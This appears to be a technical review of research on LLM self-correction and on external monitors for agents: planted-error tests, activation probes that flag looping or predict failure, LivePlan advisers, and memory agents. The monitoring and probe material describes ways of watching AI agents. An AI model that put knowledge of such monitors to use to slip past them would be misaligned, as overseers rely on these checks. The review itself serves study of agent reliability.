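Small models do much worse on a different kind of test. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate large model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, without being asked to check anything.

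This setup is closer to an agent's situation than a separate review, because an agent also continues from a history that may contain its own mistakes. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer with and without the planted error. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
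|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo | 12 billion | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

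Silver and colleagues stress that every model recovered at least sometimes, including those not specially trained to reason. The size of the drop matters more to someone running a small model, because each of the three smallest models lost between 77 and 79 points on GSM8K, on problems it could usually solve.

The models come from different families, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. QwQ, which its developers trained to reason at length, did better than two models more than twice as large. But when another model had written the start of the solution, QwQ solved only 24.0% of the GSM8K problems, because it often failed to resume its usual self-checking. An agent that takes over a half-finished task from a different model might have the same problem.

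Silver and colleagues suspect that the errors they planted are easier to notice than those a model makes naturally, since the model would have been unlikely to write the planted ones. If so, the small models' real ability to recover is even lower than measured.

### Models trained to reason

R1's recovery from planted errors suggests that training in reasoning can change the picture. It does not follow that asking such a model for another revision will help. In the experiments by Liu and Meng, revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points, left o4-mini's unchanged and lowered GPT-5's, although all three are reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points. The other models lost accuracy. (Liu and Meng count seven models, but the outcomes they list add up to eight.)

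The experiments also tested a method that stops revision when further rounds would do harm. The method worked, but asking the models to state their confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, more than o3-mini had gained from revising.

One possible explanation is that a strong model has already caught its easy mistakes before it answers. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls a version of this the error depth hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them come from misunderstanding the problem, and a second look rarely fixes those. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to three models that were not trained to reason at length, then asked each to correct its wrong answers.

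| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

The strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected 17% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox, but DeepSeek-Chat's 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which contains the entire interval for GPT-3.5.

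The evidence for the hypothesis is also weak. The models classified their own errors, so the finding that DeepSeek-Chat made deeper mistakes depends on how well it could recognize what had gone wrong.

Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment measures r but not d. For a strong model, d matters more. DeepSeek-Chat answered 470 problems correctly and fixed five of the rest, so spoiling six of those 470 answers, or 1.3%, would have made revision harmful overall. Li reports that GPT-3.5 corrected up to 68% of its errors when it could reflect for three rounds, but this figure also covers only wrong answers, and it is the best rate from any round, when a deployer would not know which round to stop at.

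### Finding an error and fixing it

An outside detector makes most sense if models can repair their mistakes but fail to notice them, because pointing out a mistake would then be enough for the agent to fix it. Kamoi and colleagues support this premise. They reviewed earlier research and concluded that producing feedback is the bottleneck in self-correction.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests self-correction more directly by placing the same error in the user's message and in the model's own output. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but does not apply it to its own output. The benchmark measures how far correction falls short when the error is in the model's own text, and reports this "blind spot" as 64.5%.

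The researchers also looked for the cause in fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found a pattern in the activations that tracks whose turn it is in the conversation. When they altered the activations along that pattern, the models began to correct errors in their own output, which means they already had the knowledge to do so.

This suggests that someone without the resources to run a second model could copy the agent's recent steps into a fresh prompt to the same model and present them as somebody else's work. The new call might catch errors that the agent overlooks in its own history. But the benchmark does not measure how often such a call would also find fault with good work.

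False alarms are a serious risk whenever a model judges itself. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models decided after each round whether their answer needed more work. They could not reliably recognize correct answers and, over several rounds, turned them into wrong ones. The paper concludes that a model's overall accuracy in judging answers is a poor predictor of whether correction will help, because it doesn't show how many correct answers the model leaves alone.

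The detection rates in Li's experiment cover only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong answers as wrong. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its own, yet corrected 29% when asked to check its work. Solving a problem again can evidently fix an answer that the model would have called correct.

Li also tested whether knowing the location of an error helps. Each model identified the step where it thought its solution had gone wrong and tried again with that step as a hint. Corrections fell by more than 40% for GPT-3.5 and by more than half for Claude 3 Haiku. Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight.

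The models produced these hints without help, so the hints could easily have been wrong. The experiment therefore does not refute the case for outside detection, but it does show that the case depends on the detector locating errors more accurately than the agent can. Otherwise, the detector's warnings may leave the agent worse off than a general request to check.

For some errors, ordinary software can meet that standard. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that reads a model's reasoning as the model writes it, extracts mathematical claims and tests them without calling another model. When a claim fails, the checker stops the model, keeps the faulty step and discards everything after it. It then adds a note that the line is incorrect and gives the actual values of the two sides of the equation. The note doesn't include the right derivation or the final answer, so the model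 must make the repair itself. The system allows at most three rollbacks per question to prevent endless interruptions.

Few of an agent's mistakes are false equations, and many can't be found by checking a single line. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for a flight. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed the airport code there. It recognized the problem at step 5 but did not return to the airline's site until step 8.

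A monitor that intervened at step 4 might have saved several steps. At step 5, it would have repeated what the agent had already recognized, though advice on how to get back could still have helped. The paper therefore records recognition and recovery separately, and treats the timing of help as a trade-off between giving the agent a chance to recover and preventing more wasted steps.

The right correction method can also depend on the type of failure. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduces the CorrectBench benchmark, sorted failed corrections on 250 science questions and 500 mathematics problems into six main categories. It proposes a controller that chooses a correction method based on the category of failure it detects. This controller would again need to diagnose failures accurately.

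### Training small models to check themselves

Someone who can change a model's weights may be able to improve its self-correction and avoid running a monitor. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* trains a model in repeated rounds on filtered examples. Khan and Khan object that this takes a substantial amount of data. That matters less for a deployer who plans to run the same small model on thousands of similar tasks, since training is mostly done once, while a monitor uses extra resources on every run.

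*S²R* (2025) teaches a model to check and correct answers through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and is rewarded for good results. It compares two ways of checking an answer: solving the problem again, and examining the answer without re-solving the problem. These were the results on 500 competition mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model.

| Way of checking | Accuracy over all checks | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers caught |
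|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem again | 80.1% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Examine the answer | 65.7% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Solving the problem again was more accurate overall, but examining the answer caught more of the wrong first answers. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, solving them all again would catch 67 errors and reject 114 correct answers, while examining the answers would catch 78 and reject about 205. Examining the answers makes sense only if errors are common or a rejection does little harm.

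Models also tended to solve the problem again even when told not to. This weakens the assumption that judging an answer takes less capacity than producing one, at least for mathematics. If a small model has to redo the work to check it, the check takes about as much computation as another attempt and is likely to fail on the same hard problems.

Developers can also distill a large reasoning model, which means training a small model to imitate its output. Silver and colleagues note that DeepSeek passed on R1's self-checking behavior to models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, which a deployer can download. However, Khan and Khan cite research by Pipis and colleagues in which smaller distilled models got stuck repeating themselves significantly more than the models they were trained to imitate. A distilled model may therefore need less help with reasoning errors but still benefit from a simple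 check for repetition.

### A self-regulating agent against a supervised one

*Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) directly compared self-correction with a separate monitor in an agent that designs battery packs. The pack had to supply 400 volts, hold at least 50 ampere-hours (Ah), deliver 48 amperes continuously at no more than 60°C, and fit in a box measuring 1,000 by 1,000 by 250 millimeters. The agent had to maximize capacity within those limits. It chose the cells' positions, spacing and connections. Software then calculated the pack's performance and reported any limits it broke.

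In the plain loop, the agent read these results and tried again. It could stop once it had a valid design and was confident that no meaningful improvement remained. Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*.

The self-regulating agent also received a summary of its progress. It had instructions to set goals, assess whether it was improving or stalling, identify the main obstacle and consider alternatives. In the co-regulation arm, a second agent read the summary, made that assessment and sent strategic advice to the designer. Every agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Xu and colleagues ran each arm 30 times, with a limit of 30 designs per run.

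| | Plain loop | Self-regulation | Co-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid final design | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mean capacity | 72.07 Ah | 106.08 Ah | 141.17 Ah |
| Median capacity | 62.5 Ah | 100 Ah | 160 Ah |
| Standard deviation | 20.5 Ah | 45.6 Ah | 48.5 Ah |
| Lowest and highest capacity | 50 and 135 Ah | 50 and 192.5 Ah | 50 and 187.5 Ah |
| Mean number of designs tried | 9.07 | 9.10 | 9.37 |

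The paper's discussion section swaps the first two means, but its statistical tests match the values in the table. Co-regulation had an advantage of 35 Ah over self-regulation (p = 0.005). The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 11 to 59 Ah, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Much of the difference came from how the agents dealt with heat. An agent can cool the pack by spacing the cells farther apart, but this uses up room. It can also connect more cells in parallel, so that each carries less current. This is very effective because heat in a cell rises with the square of the current, and the extra cells also increase capacity. The plain loop tended to widen the gaps. None of its final designs reached 6,048 cells (140 Ah), while nine of the self-regulating agent's and 20 of the supervised agent's did.

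The self-regulating agent nevertheless produced the best design, at 192.5 Ah, which matched the best the researchers could construct. The supervisor made good solutions more frequent but did not make any new solution possible.

The improvement could have come from the additional computation rather than from having a separate judge. Co-regulation added a model call before every new attempt, so an average run used roughly 18 calls instead of nine, and no arm of the experiment gave the self-regulating agent an extra call to review its own progress. Xu and colleagues measure cost by the number of designs tried, which is reasonable because simulations are usually the expensive part of engineering, but a deployer's bill for model calls would almost double.

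This is also not a comparison with intrinsic self-correction, because the agents in all three arms received accurate outside measurements of every design, including the capacity it reached and the limits it broke. The agents had to judge whether a better design existed, so they typically failed by settling too early for a mediocre one. Because 89 of the 90 runs ended with a valid design, the results provide almost no information about r or d.

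The step from the plain loop to self-regulation also added a progress summary and explicit instructions to pursue better designs at once. The instructions use very few resources, so it would be useful to know how much of the 34 Ah gain they produced alone.

All 90 runs used the same battery design task, so they show how much the model's results vary on that task but not whether supervision would help on others. Battery design may be unusually favorable to supervision, because a single change of strategy both solves the heat problem and raises capacity. An agent that already has a good strategy has less to gain from advice to reconsider.

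The result counts against the LivePlan paper's view that an adviser must be more capable than the agent, because here the same model filled both roles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the advice acted as a fresh reminder at the end of a long context, where models tend to use information well. The blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* suggests another explanation, that a model may respond better to criticism that appears to come from someone else.

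Researchers could test the first explanation with a fixed reminder, which needs no extra model calls. They could test the second by having the agent write its own assessment and then returning it to the agent as a message from a colleague. Someone who cannot afford a supervisor could use either method, but Xu and colleagues tested neither. They also used one of the most capable models available at the time, and they suggest smaller models that can run locally, such as Qwen 3.5, for future work.

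## A monitor for small models: the Cognitive Companion study

Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion study, published in April 2026, tested outside monitoring on much smaller models than the one in the battery experiment. Their main agent was Gemma 4 E4B, an open model with about 4.5 billion parameters by their count. They also tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a validation.

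### How the two monitors work

The agent answers a question in six steps of written reasoning, without tools. After every second step, a monitor classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. For example, an agent working on the Liar Paradox, the puzzle of whether "this sentence is false" is true, is on track if its steps add something new. It is looping if it keeps switching between calling the sentence true and false, drifting if it starts discussing the history of logic, and stuck if it keeps writing without making progress.

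In one version, the monitor makes a second call to the agent's own model, as described earlier. Software reads the status and the guidance from separate fields of the reply. If the status is anything other than "on track", the software silently adds the guidance to the agent's context, and the agent goes on to its next step.

The other version uses the probe, which reads layer 28 of Gemma. It puts the 2,560 numbers from that layer, x, into a logistic regression:

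$$P(\text{degraded}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights w, one for each number, and the constant b. The system intervenes when the probability exceeds 0.55. "Degraded" covers looping, drifting and being stuck, so the probe does not distinguish between them. Khan and Khan measured no added running time for this version, which suggests that it inserts a ready-made message rather than having a model write one. If so, the two versions differ in their advice as well as in how they detect trouble, and either could cause a difference in results.

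### Two experiments with Gemma

The first experiment tested the own-model monitor on the Liar Paradox in two sessions. Khan and Khan measured repetition as the word overlap between consecutive steps, which is the number of distinct words the two steps share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. In the session they tabulate, the monitor intervened once, after step 2. Mean overlap was 0.176, compared with 0.367 without the monitor, a 52% reduction. The abstract gives a range of 52–62% for "loop-prone tasks", but this experiment used only one such task.

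Less overlap does not necessarily mean better reasoning, since an agent that changes the subject also stops repeating itself. Gemma rated its own steps 9.3 out of 10 with the monitor and 8.8 without it, and it completed the task both times.

In the second experiment, Gemma worked on each of six tasks three times alone, three times with the own-model monitor and three times with the probe, for a total of 54 runs. It then scored its own steps for relevance, progress and coherence. The table gives each monitor's effect as Cohen's d, the difference in mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

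| Task | Type | Own-model monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | Drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| **Mean** | | **+0.047** | **+0.471** |

By the paper's convention, the own-model monitor's average effect is negligible and the probe's is small. The own-model monitor also had no average effect on repetition (+0.014), so the 52% reduction did not hold across the wider set of tasks. The probe reduced repetition (mean effect −0.646).

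Six tasks are too few to establish the probe's advantage. Treating them as a sample of possible tasks gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to +1.5 for the probe's mean effect on scores, and about −0.2 to +1.0 for its lead over the own-model monitor. Most of the gain comes from the Liar Paradox task, without which the probe's mean effect falls to +0.16.

The individual figures are weaker still. The value −0.82 appears three times in the table. With three runs per condition, d takes exactly this value when five of the six scores are equal and one monitored run scores lower by any amount. Khan and Khan call any effect beyond 0.8 large, so each of these "large" harms may reflect only a single slightly worse run.

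The results also contain direct evidence of noise. In several cases a monitor never intervened, yet the agent scored as well as or better than it did alone. Khan and Khan tentatively call this a presence effect and list three possible causes: bias in the self-scoring, random variation, and some kind of priming. Priming seems unlikely if the monitor added nothing to the agent's context. Random variation is the simplest explanation, because Gemma ran at a temperature of 1.0. Random variation could also have produced many of the other differences in the table.

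### The advice to choose by task type

Khan and Khan say their most practically useful finding is that the monitor's effect depends on the type of task. They suggest turning a monitor on for tasks prone to looping or drift and leaving it off for structured tasks. Their averages for each task type support this advice, but some of those averages don't match their results for individual tasks.

| Task type | Own-model monitor, printed | Own-model monitor, recomputed | Probe, printed | Probe, recomputed |
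|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Drift-prone | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Structured | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

The error is almost certainly in the printed averages by type. Each type has two tasks, so the mean of the three averages should equal the overall mean. The paper gives overall means of +0.047 for the own-model monitor and +0.471 for the probe. The recomputed averages match these, but the printed ones average to +0.10 and +0.35.

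The corrected figures give little support for choosing by task type. The own-model monitor had almost no effect on average for loop-prone tasks, where it was supposed to help, or for structured tasks, where it was supposed to do harm. The probe had a positive average for all three types. Results varied more within a type than between types. The own-model monitor scored +0.71 on one loop-prone task and −0.82 on the other, and its scores on the two structured tasks were just as far apart.

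Task type may still matter, but two tasks of each type are too few to show it. A deployer would do better to measure how often the agent fails on a given kind of task than to rely on whether the task is labelled structured, since the break-even condition depends on the failure rate.

### What the probe learned

The own-model monitor labelled the probe's training data by judging the agent after each of eight steps per task. The better of two collections had 35 labelled steps, or about five runs' worth, and ten of those steps were degraded.

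The researchers trained a separate probe on each of four layers. All four ranked their training examples perfectly, but this is weak evidence that they work, because a classifier with 2,560 adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of 35 examples. Cross-validation, which trains the probe on some of the examples and tests it on the rest, in rotation, is more informative. It gave an AUROC of 0.84 for layer 28, 0.78 for layer 20, and 0.72 for layers 34 and 40. With only ten degraded steps, a 95% interval for the best score runs from about 0.67 to 1.0, so the data do not show that layer 28 is better than the others. The highest of four noisy scores also tends to overstate how well that probe performs.

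A second collection produced 32 labelled steps, only three of them degraded. Cross-validation gave no result because some test portions contained no degraded steps.

The six-task experiment belongs with this second collection. The probe that produced the mean effect of +0.471 therefore appears to have been trained on three degraded examples, and the AUROC of 0.84 comes from a different probe, trained on the earlier data. Khan and Khan report both problems and set a target of at least 200 examples of each class for future work.

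The Cognitive Companion paper also acknowledges that the training tasks overlap with the test tasks, so the probe could have learned to recognize topics. If most of the degraded steps came from the Liar Paradox, the probe might intervene whenever the agent wrote about paradoxes, whether or not it was looping. Testing the probe on new tasks would show whether it has this problem.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for probes in *Doomed from the Start*. They trained linear probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail its task, using actual outcomes as labels rather than another monitor's judgments. The probes could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Monitors that used only the agent's visible behavior were consistently weaker, and adding behavioral information to the probes did not improve them. This supports Khan and Khan's suggestion that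 activations contain signs of trouble that the written output lacks.

However, a probe that predicts failure after one round may be detecting that the task is hard, before the agent has made any mistake. That is enough for Ruan and colleagues' purpose, which was to save computation by abandoning hopeless runs, but it gives a monitor little to base advice on. Unlike advice, stopping a run and starting again doesn't require the model to understand anything, which is an advantage for someone with a small model. But every false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded.

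### Whether small models loop more

Khan and Khan argue for their monitor partly by claiming that small distilled models loop more than the models they imitate. Their reference list gives the wrong title and co-authors for the source, which is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025). The claim itself is accurate, with an important condition about temperature.

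Pipis and colleagues gave reasoning models problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. These are the shares of looping responses at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token.

| Models | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
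| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, and Khan and Khan ran Gemma at 1.0, so their agent may have looped less than the figures for small models suggest. Looping also occurred mainly in reasoning models. Some instruction-tuned models barely looped, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the two very small models in Khan and Khan's study, looped somewhat.

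One mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose explains why a small model goes back over earlier material. Suppose the training examples take a productive next step 70% of the time and go back 30% of the time. A model that has fully learned the task will usually move forward. A weaker model may have learned to move forward but not to distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five steps 14%. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, which makes it the most probable single action, so at zero temperature the model takes it every time.

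A higher temperature lets the model escape a loop by chance, but the model still can't reliably pick the right step. Pipis and colleagues took one looping response from the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3, cut it off just before the final loop, and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. At zero temperature, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem. Only one of the student's continuations included such an insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1.0, the counts were eight for the student and 32 for the teacher.

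This is a single example, but it shows why detecting a loop may not be enough. Telling the student that it is repeating itself would leave it with the same five options and no better way to choose among them. Useful guidance would have to name the right step, which a second copy of the student is unlikely to know. A deployer who runs a small model at zero temperature can still try raising the temperature, at no cost, before building a monitor.

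Agents that call tools may also repeat themselves because a record of a failed call can make the model more likely to make that call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including a Llama 3.2 model the same size as Khan and Khan's. He measured the probability that a model would make a particular faulty call, out of four candidates, before and after the record showed that the call had failed. The average probability rose from 6% to 54%. For Llama 3.2 it rose from 1% to 25%.

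To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate success or failure. The probability of repeating the call rose almost as much. He attributes 83% of the effect to the model's tendency to copy a call that is already in its context. A longer error message with a hint about the right argument did not measurably change repetition, but quoting the failed call in the message roughly doubled the probability of repeating it.

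A monitor for a small agent should therefore describe the failed action in general terms rather than quote it. In full runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 31% of failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Replacing each failed call in the record with a short description reduced this to 16%, and blocking the exact text during generation reduced it to 8%. Deleting the failed step raised it to 80%, because the model ran at zero temperature and repeated the action when it saw the same context. Neither the descriptions nor the blocking increased the number of tasks solved. The model often had no better action to take.

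### Whether very small models can use guidance

In their third experiment, Khan and Khan tried the own-model monitor on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, using three tasks for each.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of interventions | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in quality score | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Change in word overlap | +0.006 | −0.121 |
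| Tasks improved | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The Cognitive Companion study suggests that there may be a size threshold, somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 billion parameters, below which models cannot reliably act on guidance. At least three explanations fit these results equally well.

The monitor may have given bad advice. Khan and Khan state that the agent and the own-model monitor use the same base model, so in this experiment the monitor was apparently as small as the agent. A 1-billion-parameter model had to diagnose its own reasoning, write useful guidance and put both into the right fields. *InT* (2026) gives some idea of how much the adviser's size matters. In that study, models compared a 4-billion-parameter model's failed reasoning with a reference solution and proposed a correction. Corrections from a 30-billion-parameter model led to about twice the accuracy of the small model's own. A monitor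 in the middle of a task has no reference solution, so its job is harder.

The agent may have failed to use good advice, or the measure may have missed an improvement. For this experiment, Khan and Khan replaced self-scoring with a rough formula based mainly on response length and simple checks for completeness. A change of exactly 0.000 for both models is suspicious, because randomly sampled text should vary at least slightly in quality. One would expect this result if every response was long enough to get the same score. Repetition in Llama's text did fall by 0.121, compared with 0.191 in the Liar Paradox session, so the guidance may have had some effect that the quality score could not detect.

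The evidence that monitoring works above the size boundary is no stronger. Khan and Khan count Gemma as a model on which monitoring works, but the own-model monitor's mean effect on Gemma was only +0.047. The evidence for a boundary is therefore a null result on small models and a nearly null result on a larger one, and the two results use different measures of quality.

Later experiments with checkable results count against a sharp cutoff. Gumaan changed the prompt of his 0.5-billion-parameter agent to include a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls. The agent then solved 14 of 24 tasks, up from ten. The published 95% interval for the gain, 4 to 33 percentage points, excludes zero. However, the interval matches a result in which four tasks were gained and none lost, and on a two-sided test, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Gumaan could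 not explain the improvement, since the instruction did not clearly reduce repetition. The result is still a hint that a model far below the supposed cutoff can benefit from a sentence of advice.

Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, tested a much stronger form of help. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the opening of a 70-billion-parameter model's answer and let it write its own complete response. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose steadily with the length of the opening, and even the shortest openings helped. On two sets of programming problems, openings shorter than about 40% of the full answer gave no reliable gain, while longer ones gave large gains. The opening of a worked answer is far more specific than a monitor's advice and may contain most of the solution. The 3-billion-parameter model also falls between the sizes that Khan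 and Khan tested, so this result doesn't show whether a 1-billion-parameter model would benefit.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examined how hints and model size affect accuracy across several model families. Accuracy rose smoothly with more hints for every model tested, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at each hint level. The paper treats hints and model size as partly interchangeable, with an exchange rate between them. On this view, a smaller model needs more hints to reach the same accuracy, but hints don't stop working below any particular size.

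*Feedback Over Form* (2026) combined models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to write code and found that this improved results only if the models could see what happened when the code ran. This fits the earlier findings on self-correction and suggests that a deployer with a very small coding agent should work on tests before adding a second model call.

Where no such test exists, a deployer might store advice from a large model in advance. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) built a bank of corrections from a large model's feedback (Qwen3-Max) and applied them to small models by altering their internal activations as they worked. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the stored corrections matched or beat live feedback from Qwen3-Max. The method needs access to the small model's internals, but no connection to the large model during a task. The agent also doesn't have to understand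 written advice, because the corrections are not delivered as text.

Size alone does not guarantee that a model can use feedback, either. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, which is well above Khan and Khan's proposed boundary, solved none of a set of planning puzzles even with feedback and repeated attempts, while the larger models tested improved. The puzzles were too hard for it, and feedback on failed attempts did not give it the ability it lacked.

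A direct test is more useful than a parameter count for predicting whether a monitor will help an agent. In this test, the strongest available model writes advice for each of a few dozen runs that the agent has failed, and the agent tries each again with and without the advice. If the advice doesn't help, a monitor built on the agent's own model is very unlikely to help. If it does, the remaining problem is to get advice of similar quality at a price the deployer can afford.

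## Experiments with frozen agents and a stronger or trained adviser

A deployer who cannot change an agent can still improve the advice it receives, either by using a stronger model as the adviser or by training a small model to advise. Researchers have tried both on tasks that a program can score. Most of these experiments are larger than the Cognitive Companion study, but most also use larger agents.

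### A stronger adviser that fixed rules call in

LivePlan, Liu and colleagues' system for coding agents, keeps two running records of each trajectory. One is a graph in which every distinct action or thought is a node and arrows show the order of the steps. The other lists the phase each step belongs to: finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code or testing the edit.

Problems appear as simple patterns in these records. An arrow back to an earlier node means the agent has repeated an action, and several loops in a row mean it is oscillating. A missing phase means it has skipped part of its plan, for example by submitting an untested fix. Staying in one phase too long counts as stagnation. Liu and colleagues set that limit at seven steps because the longest stay averaged 5.6 steps in ordinary runs that succeeded and 7.6 in those that failed. These averages are close, so the rule probably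 also flags many runs that are going well.

LivePlan checks each proposed action against these patterns before running it. When one matches, the agent receives either a stock message or, if the adviser last wrote at least five steps ago, the adviser's recommendation. LivePlan blocks the action only if the agent is oscillating or has skipped a phase, and at most five times in a row.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete fix for a bug in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, and then got stuck on test scripts that would not run. Alone, it ended at step 55 without a working fix. With LivePlan, the agent triggered the rule for prolonged testing at step 22, and the adviser recommended leaving the tests and editing the core logic. The agent did so and submitted a correct fix at step 33.

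The main test used the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of issues reported in real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the rules and stock messages but had no adviser, and a version that had no monitor and called the adviser every five steps.

| Agent | Alone | No adviser | No monitor | Full LivePlan |
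|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76% | 25.00% | 28.79% | 34.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17% | 18.94% | 26.14% | 28.41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.17% | 54.54% | 57.95% |

Most of the gain depends on the content of the stronger model's advice. Adding that advice to the rules raised success by 9.1, 9.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The rules contributed less, adding 5.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points compared with giving advice on a fixed schedule. The percentages are consistent with a set of 264 tasks, so the 2.3-point difference for Gemini would be only six tasks.

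The rules also did little to select which runs received advice, since LivePlan called the adviser in 83% to 94% of them. They mainly affected when and how often the advice arrived. LivePlan intervened 1.5 to 3 times per run on average, while the fixed schedule intervened 3.3 to 7.4 times and caused more runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

To check whether luck explained the gains, Liu and colleagues ran each agent twice without help and kept only the tasks that ended the same way both times. On these tasks, LivePlan gained 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. These gains are only about 60% as large as the original ones, though Liu and colleagues call them comparable. They could be too low, because the excluded tasks may be the ones where a little advice makes the most difference. Stock messages alone gained 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 for Gemini and nothing for MiniMax, which is weak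 evidence that rules would help a deployer who lacks the resources to run an adviser.

On SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark, the full system raised success by 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 points.

### Helpers that take notes or run checks

A helper may be useful because it has information that the agent lacks or has stopped using. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe agents that notice a requirement early in a task and later violate it while fixing something else. The requirement may still be in the agent's context, but it no longer affects what the agent does. The researchers call this behavioral state decay.

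The remedy is a memory agent, a second model that runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. It reads the task, the most recent steps and its own notes. The notes hold stable facts, such as requirements and file paths, and a history of what the working agent has tried and what happened. A private section, which the working agent never sees, tracks progress and open risks. The memory agent updates the notes, then either writes a short reminder or stays silent. Its instructions discourage general strategic advice.

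With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus 4.6 was both the memory agent and the agent performing the tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points.

The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* gives an example from the airline tasks. A customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed a regular customer. Working alone, the agent granted compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the agent to rely on the records. The article also reports that showing the agent all the notes at every step worked less well than selective reminders. A version that always gave a reminder remained competitive, but its gains were less consistent across domains. An adviser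 without lasting notes helped in some areas and hurt in others.

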